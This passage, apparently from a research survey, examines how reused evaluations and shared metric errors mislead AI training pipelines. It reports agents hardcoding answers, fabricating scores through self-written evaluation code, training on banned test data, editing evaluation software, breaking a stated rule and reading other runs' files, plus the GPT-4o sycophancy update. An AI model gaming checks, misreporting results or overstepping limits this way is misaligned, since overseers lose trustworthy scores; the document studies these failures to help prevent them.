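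Bertran and colleagues suspect that this is because good training strategies are short. A strategy such as "fine-tune this model with this learning rate and batch size" has no room for the peculiarities of thousands of validation examples. They tested the idea with two more agents:

1. A compressor read the explorer's logs and described its strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens.
2. A reproducer received only that description and the training data, and trained a model from it.

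The explorers set a new best validation score 41 times. With descriptions of either 32 or 64 tokens, the reproducer matched the explorer in 38 of these cases. All the failures were on the two image-recognition tasks. A language-model recipe with about 30 nonstandard settings still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but stopped working at 8, which left out details such as the batch size. Reproducers given a blank description did about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the descriptions carried information.

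The 38 matches out of 41 are weaker evidence than they sound, because a match only required a score within 5 percent of the explorer's. On SST-2, a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, the agents reached about 94.3 percent accuracy in a related set of runs. Any score above 89.8 percent would then count as a match, and a reproducer given a blank description reached 91.1. On the census task, the agents reached 81.9 percent, so the threshold would be 78.0, and a blank description led to 79.2. A match on these two tasks, which account for 8 of the 41 cases, therefore shows very little. A match is more informative on the gene-expression task, where the agents reached 74.9 percent and a blank description led to 61.8.

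The margin is also too wide to detect the ordinary winner's curse, which in the running example overstates a score of 70 by 1.25 points, or less than 2 percent. The length of the description doesn't guarantee much by itself either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the formula for a 32-token description allows an error of almost 20 points. Bertran and colleagues say that this bound is loose, and it covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

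#### One bit of feedback

In the second experiment, the explorer received only one bit of feedback after each attempt, indicating whether the new model had beaten the best so far. This is a stricter version of the Ladder, which also reports the new best score. On all eight tasks, the holdout performance of explorers with one-bit feedback was as good as that of explorers that saw full scores, or slightly better.

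One-bit feedback also gives a much better guarantee. Bertran and colleagues allowed at most 50 attempts and seven improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 attempts in about 14 million ways. Those are all the histories that could lead to a seventh improvement. Hoeffding's inequality can cover every one of them, which gives

margin = √(ln(2 × 14 million/δ)/2n)

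where δ is the share of the error budget for that improvement, here 0.05/7. With 5,000 examples, the margin is 4.7 points. If the explorer had seen all 50 scores, the same reasoning would give about 21 points. A sharper inequality for right-or-wrong answers narrows the margins on the five classification tasks to between 0.6 and 2.5 points.

On these tasks, hiding the scores did no harm and made the final result easier to trust. The agents probably needed only one bit because the improvements they found were large. A team comparing learning rates whose scores differ by a third of a point may lose more by hiding them. The guarantee is also weaker on small benchmarks. With 1,000 questions, the formula above gives a margin of 10.5 points.

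#### How much of this is due to large evaluation sets

The validation sets in these runs were large, with 5,000 to 50,000 examples, or five million tokens for the language model. If an agent tries 50 equally good models and any two differ on 10 percent of the examples, the winner's measured accuracy is too high by 0.7 points with 5,000 examples and 0.2 points with 50,000, which is too little to notice on a plot. On a benchmark with 1,000 questions it would be 1.6 points too high, so scores on a benchmark of that size are likely to be less reliable than those of Bertran and colleagues.

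*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found a more visible gap. Six types of agent worked on 18 machine-learning research tasks three times each, for 324 runs in total. Each agent had 100 attempts to improve existing research code and saw only validation scores. To average across tasks, the paper divided each improvement by the range between the worst and best possible scores. On this scale, the agents improved the test score by 0.13 to 0.19 on average, and the average gap between validation and test improvement was 0.025 to 0.045.

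The gap was between 13 and 30 percent of the average improvement, depending on the agent. This gap includes differences in both directions and ordinary noise, so the real overstatement is probably smaller. Either way, most of the improvement held up on the test set. The simplest agent, which keeps any change that raises the validation score, improved the test score by 0.192, almost as much as the best agent (0.193). As in the experiment with REUSE, accepting every apparent gain did no visible harm to the final model.

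### Agents that can reach the answers

The results change when agents have access to the evaluation data. Bertran and colleagues repeated their experiment but gave the explorer all validation examples and told it to maximize validation performance at all costs. They also shrank the validation sets of five tasks, in one case from 5,000 images to 200. Explorers set a new best score 102 times in these runs, and in 38 cases the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the holdout result.

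The agents overfit deliberately by training on the validation examples, either mixing them into the training data or switching to them in a second phase. They did this on every task, including the three whose validation sets kept their original size.

Reproducers with a 128-token description matched none of these 38 results, so the test caught every case of overfitting. They also failed to match 6 of the other 64, a false alarm rate of 9 percent. Catching all 38 is not very surprising, because a reproducer never sees the validation data and so can hardly match a score that came from training on them. A team with a holdout would find the same overfitting more easily by scoring the model on the holdout. Reproduction is more useful to someone who has a recipe and the training data but no holdout.

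#### Memorized verses

Agents can exploit their data without being told to. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, had Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work on a real product, an app that checks recitations of the Quran. The agents had to write a program that finds which verses appear in a noisy transcript and where each one begins and ends. The score adds up three kinds of error, and a program that does nothing scores 2.0. Each agent had three runs, each limited to an hour or 30 attempts.

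The first study had no holdout, and the report on failed examples included the correct verse numbers. Both agents developed the same general algorithm. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 attempts with an average error of 0.078. Codex kept going and reached 0.007, in part by writing answers into the program. Its three final programs contained 39, 19 and 41 verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. One entry in a Codex program assigned the correct verse to a single garbled recording.

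For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues added a holdout, removed the correct answers from the failure reports, told both agents about the holdout and isolated the runs from one another. The memorized verse numbers disappeared. Because they made all four changes at once, the study can't show which was responsible, though removing the answers left much less to memorize.

Codex still had the larger optimism gap, averaging 0.231 against 0.052 for Claude Code. Nearly all of this difference comes from one mistake. The holdout contained only two recordings that were not from the Quran, and one Codex program misclassified one of them, which added 0.5 to its error. Without that mistake, Codex's average gap would be about 0.065. Codex did better than Claude Code on the holdout at finding and splitting verses, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121.

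A model with a large optimism gap can still be good. In two of its runs, Codex reduced the training error to about 0.008 while the holdout error was about ten times as high, yet those two programs were among the three best on the holdout. The training error was useless for predicting the holdout error, but the extra attempts did no harm. The agent with the largest gap also wrote the best program in the study, so a team that rejected that agent because of its gap would have lost the program.

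The runs also needed to be isolated from one another. During the first attempts at the second study, a Codex run used a shared version-control database to read another run's unfinished solution, and Claude Code twice saved notes for future runs. Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the affected runs and started again. An agent therefore has access to every file it can find, whether or not the developers consider it evaluation data.

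#### Fabricated results

In the previous examples, the agents' scores came from programs or models they submitted. Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026), in *DeltaML-Bench*, also found cases that looked like fabrication. They gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 the code and data of 48 research papers and asked them to improve the published results. The scoring program ran an evaluation function the agent supplied, so an agent could write one that just returned a good score. An audit looked for hardcoded results, missing checkpoints and implausible training logs.

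The share of flagged runs depended heavily on the *scaffold*, the software that gives a language model its tools and organizes its work. With a standard scaffold, the audit flagged 33.3 to 47.9 percent of the Claude runs and 9.4 to 10.9 percent of the GPT-5 runs. With the researchers' own scaffold, which searches through many solutions and reflects on failures, the audit flagged none of the 576 scheduled runs.

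A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is unknown. Moukpe and colleagues did not test the parts of their scaffold separately, and they did not measure how often the audit misses cheating or flags honest work. The audit may have been worse at detecting any cheating by the second scaffold's agents. With either scaffold, a developer can prevent the crudest of these tricks by computing the score with code that the agent can't edit.

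#### Agents that run post-training

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the pipeline in the running example. An agent receives a small base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one graphics processor. It finds its own training data, picks the training method and hyperparameters, and decides which model to submit. There are four base models and seven benchmarks, so running each combination three times takes 84 runs.

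In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for the untrained base models and 51.1 percent for their developers' official post-trained versions. Newer agents do better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.5 percent for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on one base model, compared with 44.8 percent for that model's official version, though a result for one model isn't comparable with an average over four.

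The rules forbid training on the test questions, and the agents generally acknowledged this. Another language model audited each run and raised 23 contamination flags among the newly tested agents, 12 of them for Opus 4.6 in 84 runs. Eight of those 12 concerned HumanEval, a programming test that accounted for only 12 of Opus 4.6's runs. If no run drew two flags, the auditor flagged two thirds of its HumanEval runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no flags.

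The most blatant violation here was by MiniMax M2.5, which loaded all 448 questions of the science test GPQA into its training data and repeated them ten times. Opus 4.6's case is harder to classify, because human teams also study their benchmark errors and collect data to fix them. It looked up which function-calling questions its model had failed, by number, and generated training examples for exactly those failures. Such targeting is why seeing individual results carries a much greater risk of overfitting than seeing only an average. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on test questions, apparently by mistake, because the data set that contained them was labeled "train".

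Different agents cheated most in different studies. Codex memorized answers in the Quran experiment and Claude Code did not, but Claude models were flagged most often in the two benchmarks. The models, tools and rules also differed each time, so these results give little reason to call one company's agents honest and another's dishonest.

### Access, instructions and size

| Study | What the agents could use | Evaluation data | Result |
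|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues, main runs | Scores or one bit | 5,000 to 50,000 examples, or 5 million tokens | No visible overfitting |
| Zou and colleagues | Validation scores | Varies by task | Gap of 13 to 30 percent of the average improvement |
| Bertran and colleagues, stress test | All validation examples, with instructions to maximize the score | 200 to 5,000 examples, or 5 million tokens | Overfitting in 38 of 102 cases |
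| Askarbekuly and colleagues, first study | Correct answers in failure reports | 258 recordings | 19 to 41 verse numbers in each Codex program, none for Claude Code |
| Moukpe and colleagues | Their own evaluation function | Varies by task | 9.4 to 47.9 percent of runs flagged with one scaffold, none with the other |
| Rank and colleagues | Test questions, with a ban on training on them | 448 questions for GPQA, for example | 23 flags, 12 of them in 84 runs of one agent |

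Access to the evaluation examples seems to matter most. In the two studies where agents saw only scores, most of the measured improvement carried over to new data. Serious exploitation appeared where agents could access the examples, the answers or the scoring code. However, no study varied access alone, and the stress test also changed the instructions.

Instructions also help, but they don't protect reliably. When Rank and colleagues used simpler prompts in early trials, one agent edited the evaluation software to inflate its score. The remedy included stricter prompts, but contamination continued. In one run, an agent noted after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data with a certain paid service, then did so at hour seven after repeated failures. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the text the model could see. Withholding a file is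 more reliable because it prevents the agent from training on that file even if the agent forgets its instructions during a long run.

Quadrupling the size of an evaluation set halves chance error but cuts the gain from memorizing a fixed number of answers to a quarter. Memorizing 40 answers can add up to 15.5 points on a set of 258 examples, but less than 0.1 points on a set of 50,000. A larger set gives much less protection against an agent that can train on the whole set, because such an agent doesn't have to memorize answers one by one.

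When agents make some of a pipeline's choices, the evaluation examples should therefore be on a machine the agents can't reach, with a separate program that returns a score or a single bit. This takes little work and removes the worst cases in the table. The ordinary winner's curse remains, but the team can estimate it from the number of candidates and the size of the evaluation set.

### One metric at a time

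All of these studies look for chance error or direct exploitation of the evaluation data, and in each run the agent optimizes one metric. Even in PostTrainBench, the agent uses the same benchmark to choose the data, the hyperparameters and the final model. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several later systems that improve results on PostTrainBench by organizing the agent's workflow or its search for data. If their developers compared versions on the same benchmarks, they added another layer of selection by the same metrics.

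A single metric makes the results easy to interpret, but it misses much of what can go wrong in a real pipeline. One agent trained a version of Google's Gemma model that scored 89 percent on function calling, against 67 percent for Google's own version. Google had built a general assistant, while the agent had worked only on function calling. Rank and colleagues point out that such a model is more specialized, but the benchmark scores it only on its target task. The score therefore doesn't show how much the model lost in conversation, safety or anything else.

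A holdout from the same source can't reveal such losses either, because it measures the same thing as the validation set. The older studies have the same limit, because they tested only whether gains in image recognition were real, and found that they were.

These experiments are a fair guide to how much a reused score might overstate a model's performance. They don't show how much choosing the mixture, hyperparameters, checkpoint and release by four different metrics might shift a trait that none of the metrics measures, such as answer length or flattery. None of the experiments tested this combination of choices, and the size of the shift depends on whether the metrics reward the same mistakes.

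## Checking whether the metrics share errors

A pipeline that uses a different metric for each choice seems safer than one that uses the same metric four times, because one metric can make up for another's mistakes. How much this helps depends on how far their systematic errors differ. Suppose a team averages *m* metrics that have equally large errors, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r* across candidates. The share of the error variance that remains in the average is

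share left = (1 + (m − 1) × r) / m

Averaging four metrics leaves 25 percent of a single metric's error variance if their errors are unrelated, and 70 percent if the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0.6. Adding metrics soon stops helping much, because the share can't fall below *r*. Even a hundred metrics with that correlation would leave about 60 percent.

The same formula covers successive choices. Each choice pushes the model toward whatever its metric wrongly rewards, and the pushes add up like arrows. If each push has length 1, four pushes in unrelated directions have a combined length of 2 on average. With *r* at 0.6 the length is 3.3, and with four identical metrics it is 4. (The squares of these lengths are 25, 70 and 100 percent of 16.)

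### How errors come to be shared

A team can use language models at several stages of one pipeline. One model rates web pages for quality, and the team trains on the pages with high ratings. A related model serves as the reward model in post-training, and a third scores the candidates for release. If all three overrate confident, neatly formatted text, filtering puts more of it into the training data, post-training reinforces it, and the final evaluation scores the result as an improvement.

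Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much a judge model favors students trained on its own answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against each other. The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers in the comparison. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6 percent with one of the student models. If the two students averaged 50 percent, each would win about 62 percent of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38 percent of those judged by the other.

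Leakage fell to 8.9 percent when the judge was another model from the teacher's series, and to 2.8 percent when the judge was a more distant model from the same family. Leakage was 5.2 percent when the teachers only picked the better of two answers instead of writing the training data.

The effect also depended on the models. The two pairings of GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 had almost no leakage, while the four that included Gemini had between 16 and 28 percent. The score measures only how far two judges disagree, so it can't show whether one or both favor their own students. It would also miss any preference that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 share.

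Metrics can share errors even when no language model acts as a judge, if a team selects training data to resemble its benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes BETR, a method that ranks web documents by how closely they resemble benchmark questions and keeps the top tenth. The table gives results for models with seven billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

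| Training data | Average on 10 standard benchmarks | Average on 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Selected to resemble the 10 standard benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Selected to resemble the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Selected by a general quality filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The general filter is the fairest comparison for the first row because the second row's data targeted the benchmarks in the last column. A team that judged by the ten standard benchmarks would choose the first data set, which scores 1.7 points higher than the general filter on those benchmarks but 2.1 points lower on everything else. If the team then picked its checkpoint by the same ten benchmarks, it would still have no way to detect the loss.

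New questions from the same benchmarks wouldn't reveal the error either. In a smaller run, targeting the benchmarks' training questions worked about as well as targeting their test questions (62.3 against 62.4), so the gain doesn't come from leaked answers. The model is better at these ten tests, but the error is treating them as a measure of general ability. The general filter has some of this error too, because its developers chose its examples by testing them against benchmarks.

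### Language models make similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. Part of the agreement probably arises because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. That explanation doesn't help a team that uses several models as judges, because the judges will still accept the same plausible mistakes.

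Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more mistakes they shared, even when they came from different companies. They also used one model's answers to grade the others. This overrated models less accurate than the grader, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grader had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because their right answers counted as wrong whenever the grader had answered incorrectly.

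Other studies report error correlations, which can go directly into the formula. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models.

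| Models | Error correlation | Error variance left with four such metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 41% |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 67% |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as forecasters (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 83% |

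Kohli's result is the most reliable of these because the correct label for each item was the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges would. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Their majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the main data set, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. On two other data sets, the best judge clearly beat the panel. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, and the best single model scored 90.5 percent.

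The correlation of 0.56 for the three strongest judges is less certain. They agreed with the reference labels about 92 percent of the time, so a few wrong labels could account for much of the correlation. If 5 percent of the labels were wrong and each judge made independent mistakes on 3.3 percent of the items, the judges would appear to have this same accuracy and correlation. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels only on the ten weaker judges, which make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels have little effect on the correlation.

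Part of the forecasting figure is unavoidable, because when an event surprises everybody, all forecasts miss in the same direction, however independent the forecasters are.

Using judges from several companies doesn't stop them from sharing errors. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 for models from the same provider. The correlation between frontier and small open-weight models was much lower (0.07), and adding five small models to six frontier models doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But this mixed panel was right 91.5 percent of the time, while the three strongest judges alone reached 93.3 percent, so an independent metric helps only if it is also reasonably accurate.

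### Judges that favor related models

A shared preference for related models affects selection more than scattered mistakes do, because it consistently favors the same candidates. It is also easy to mismeasure, because when a judge from the Qwen family prefers Qwen answers, those answers may be better.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, dealt with this by keeping the candidate fixed and changing the judge. They asked, for instance, whether Qwen answers got more support from a Qwen judge than from judges of other families. In the four open-weight families, judges gave their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. Controlling for human ratings did not reduce the effect. Familiarity may partly explain it, since judges found each token of their own family's answers about twice as predictable, and accounting for this cut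 the effect by 61 percent. However, the judges were inconsistent, changing their verdict in 55 percent of cases when the two answers swapped places.

Results for other models are mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found a family preference in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama and Mistral judges. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores for the same answers and found no effect in any of three families. On medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that judges ranked their family's answers 1.27 places higher than other judges did, but that average includes models judging their own answers.

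A model's family name may be too crude a guide to which mistakes it shares with a judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes and found that judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. A team therefore has to measure how much its own judges' mistakes overlap with those of its candidates.

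### When pressure on a shared error does harm

El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the metric as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the goal and the discrepancy are independent and normally distributed, a higher score means a better candidate on average, however high the scores already are, so stronger selection does no harm. But the metric becomes less informative near the top. A correlation of 0.8 between score and goal among all candidates drops to about 0.45 among the top-scoring sixteenth.

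Very large discrepancies almost never occur with a normal distribution, because its tails are light, but they occur occasionally with a heavy-tailed one. In an invented example, the candidates' true quality and the metric's ordinary error each have a standard deviation of 1 point. One candidate in a hundred has also learned a trick that lowers its quality by 3 points but raises its score by 10. The table gives the winner's average quality relative to an average candidate that hasn't learned the trick.

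| Candidates | Winner's quality, no tricks | Winner's quality, with tricks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| 16 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| 64 | +1.7 | −0.5 |
| 256 | +2.0 | −2.2 |

A team that tried four candidates would hardly notice the problem, while one that tried 256 would nearly always release a model with the trick. The winning score would keep rising in both cases.

Whether a candidate that uses the trick gets selected depends on how much the metrics overlap. Suppose the team averages four metrics with otherwise independent errors and picks the best of 16 candidates. If the trick inflates only one metric, the other three still reflect the candidate's lower quality. Its average is then about 0.25 points, and it will usually lose to the best candidate without the trick, which scores about 2.0. If the trick inflates two metrics, the average rises to 3.5 and the candidate will usually win,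 so one closely overlapping pair among the four metrics can be enough to get it selected.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with heavy tails, selection can become counterproductive when a team keeps a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between metric and goal. For ρ = 0.9, that fraction is about half. Picking the best of 16 would require a correlation of 0.998, which no metric of general helpfulness is likely to have. The rule is too strict when the tails are light, but a team rarely knows whether its tails are heavy or light.

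Their analysis mostly assumes that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. In the normal case, the expected goal still rises with the metric if the goal varies more than the discrepancy does. The paper also constructs a heavy-tailed case in which the worst candidates have the largest discrepancies. The expected goal then falls toward its minimum as the metric rises, and it falls faster when the tail is somewhat lighter. The damage therefore depends on more than the weight of the tail, so a team also has to check whether its metric's biggest overestimates fall on bad candidates.

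#### The overoptimization curve

The best-known measurement of such harm is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Leo Gao and colleagues (2022) used a large reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, picked the best of *n* answers according to a small one, and checked the winners with the large one. The gain in true reward followed the curve

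true gain = d × (α − β × d)

where *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from their original distribution, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. (*d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.) The true gain peaks at d = α/2β and then falls, while the small model's score goes on rising. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve had β × ln d in place of β × d.

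For the best of 16, *d* is 1.35. Four such choices by the same metric would double it to 2.7 if their effects are independent. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true gain would be 0.90 after one choice, 1.00 after two, 0.97 after three and 0.87 after four, so the last two choices would reduce the true gain. But Gao and colleagues measured the curve for selecting answers and training policies (the models that reinforcement learning adjusts). It may not hold for data mixtures or learning rates, and if it does, the constants may differ.

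*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found a related effect when a model optimized for one reward model scored no better on another trained on the same data. Combining several reward models helped. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, as the formula predicts if their errors overlap less. Even these ensembles had some exploitable flaws, because all their members made similar errors. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), some later designs save compute by sharing one backbone among all members, which probably makes their errors more alike again.

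Keeping *d* small is not reliable protection either. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can stay close to the original model and still get an extremely high score but a low true reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a fixed limit on optimization. The premise seems right for most pipelines, but a team can still look for the turning point by collecting human ratings as selection proceeds.

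### Measuring the overlap

The check requires human ratings and the scores of every metric on the same candidates.

1. **Collect a common sample.** Take candidates from several choices, losers as well as winners, and have them answer the same prompts. With 64 candidates and 25 prompts, this gives 1,600 answers. Two people rate each answer without knowing which candidate wrote it. The tiny models from a mixture search can't give answers worth rating, so the team has to compute its mixture metric for larger candidates too.

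2. **Compute the residuals.** For each metric, fit a line that predicts a candidate's score from its average human rating. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one, so a positive residual means that the metric overrates the candidate. For metrics such as bits per byte, where lower is better, reverse the sign first.

3. **Correlate the residuals across candidates.** Two metrics that overrate the same candidates have a positive correlation. With 16 candidates, an estimate of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.17, and with 64 candidates about 0.08.

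4. **Replace the worst overlap.** Find the pair with the highest correlation, replace one of the two metrics and compute the correlations again.

5. **Repeat the check on the winners.** Compare each winner with randomly picked candidates from the same choice, using new prompts and new ratings.

The third step uses averages for whole candidates because correlations between errors on single answers can be badly misleading. Suppose two judges both score candidates that write long answers slightly too high, but 99 percent of the variance in their errors comes from quirks of individual answers. The correlation on single answers could be 0.21. Over 1,000 answers, the quirks mostly average out while the length bias remains, and the correlation could rise to 0.84. The low correlations in the studies of judges may therefore understate the overlap in errors that matters for choosing a model.

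Noise in the human ratings causes the opposite problem by making unrelated errors look shared. If raters happen to underrate a candidate, every metric appears to overrate it. To check, a team can compute the correlations with half of the ratings and then with all of them. If the correlations fall noticeably, noise is inflating them and the team needs more ratings.

The formula can be used to estimate how much replacing a metric reduces error. Suppose three of the four metrics are language-model judges whose errors correlate with each other at 0.7, and the fourth is an A/B test whose errors correlate with each judge's at 0.1. The average correlation is 0.4, so 55 percent of the error variance remains. Now suppose a program that checks answers directly replaces one judge, and its errors correlate with those of each other metric at 0.1. The average correlation falls to 0.2, and the remaining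 share falls to 40 percent. This assumes that the new metric's errors are no larger than the old one's.

If no replacement is available, calibration can help. Li and colleagues tested several ways to reduce a judge's preference for models trained on its answers. Changing the judge's prompt did not help, but adjusting its scores with a separate calibration set cut their measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

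Human raters have systematic errors too, and the residuals can't reveal an error that raters and metrics share. If flattery raises both the metric's score and the human rating, a flattering candidate's residual is close to zero. For questions with a verifiable answer, the team can check whether the answer is correct instead of using ratings. For the rest, it can ask some raters to judge one property at a time, such as accuracy, instead of their overall preference.

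The winners need to be checked because selection concentrates rare errors. A trick that one candidate in a hundred has learned will probably be missing from a sample of 64, but may well be present in the winner. With 400 blind comparisons between a winner and random candidates, the win rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If all four metrics show a clear gain but raters prefer the winner only half the time, the metrics probably share an error that the first sample was too small to contain.

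## Finding behavior that no single choice selected for

A model can pick up a habit that none of its developers' choices seemed to favor. People often say that such a habit "emerged" from the combination of choices. They can mean any of three things by this, and each needs a different test.

*Accumulation* happens when several choices each shift a trait in the same direction by a tolerable amount, but the total shift exceeds a limit. Suppose a team accepts flattery in up to 6 percent of answers, the baseline is 4 percent, and each of four changes adds one percentage point. Any one change gives 5 percent, but all four together give 8. The trait-shift formula describes this case, and a precise enough test of each change would detect the small increase.

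Changes *interact* when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, as when a higher learning rate reversed the ranking of two data recipes. Interaction is the strongest sense in which no single choice selected for a behavior. Testing each change separately can't reveal an interaction, however precise the tests are.

*Feedback* means that a by-product of one training step enters the data for the next and grows. Reuse alone doesn't make it grow. Suppose a share *s* of the next model's training examples comes from the current model and the rest from people. A rare verbal tic appears at rate *x* in the model's answers and at rate *h* in human text, and whoever or whatever selects the examples is *k* times as likely to keep an answer that contains the tic. If the next model reproduces the rates in its training data, then

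next rate ≈ s × k × x + (1 − s) × h

With neutral selection (k = 1), the tic fades toward the human rate. With k = 1.5 and half of the examples from the model (s = 0.5), it settles at twice the human rate. It keeps growing only if s × k is above 1. When s is 0.8 and k is 1.5, for example, it grows by at least 20 percent per generation. A growing tic therefore suggests that some metric still favors it.

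### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

For such updates, OpenAI's developers often test many small adjustments separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate it. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI, each change "had looked beneficial individually", but together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

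An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than a plain one, while each of three new signals scores it 0.5 points higher. Adding each new signal shifts a quarter of the total weight from the primary signal to the new one.

| New signals | Weight of the primary signal | Reward for flattery, compared with a plain answer |
|---|---|---|
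| 0 | 100% | −1.00 |
| 1 | 75% | −0.63 |
| 2 | 50% | −0.25 |
| 3 | 25% | +0.13 |

The reward changes by the same amount at each step, which is accumulation. But training moves a model toward whichever answer earns more, so flattery might stay rare with one or two new signals and become common with three. This would look like an interaction in the model's behavior. Whether a team finds accumulation or an interaction therefore depends on whether it measures the rewards or the answers.

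#### What the tests showed

Before launch, OpenAI's offline tests of the combined model, including tests of behavior, generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, though sycophancy wasn't explicitly on their list of things to check and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

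*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the selection in more detail, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of those, users preferred a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, but OpenAI chose it anyway because of its metrics.

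#### Whether any single choice favored sycophancy

These details also support the simpler explanation that user feedback directly favored flattery. OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that later examined HH found its training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The tendency was already known by then. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models of human preferences often favored well-written sycophantic answers over more accurate ones.

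If so, the thumbs-up reward pushed the model toward flattery, and the A/B test then picked a version that had become much more flattering. The reward and the test both relied on users' immediate reactions, so they probably shared an error.

The phrase "beneficial individually" doesn't rule this out, because it means that each change did well on the metrics OpenAI was using, which did not include sycophancy. Neither of OpenAI's reports gives a sycophancy rate for any single change, so they can't show that the changes were harmless on their own. It seems most likely that the effects of the changes added up, with one change contributing most, but the case doesn't establish that the changes interacted.

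OpenAI responded by allowing problems such as deception, hallucination or an unsuitable personality to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. It said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. The sycophancy tests probably matter most, because testing a complete model can reveal a trait only if someone measures it.

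### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a more harmless habit through several generations of models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI found this because users' complaints that the model was overfamiliar had led to a check of its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" asked for the word to be included. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

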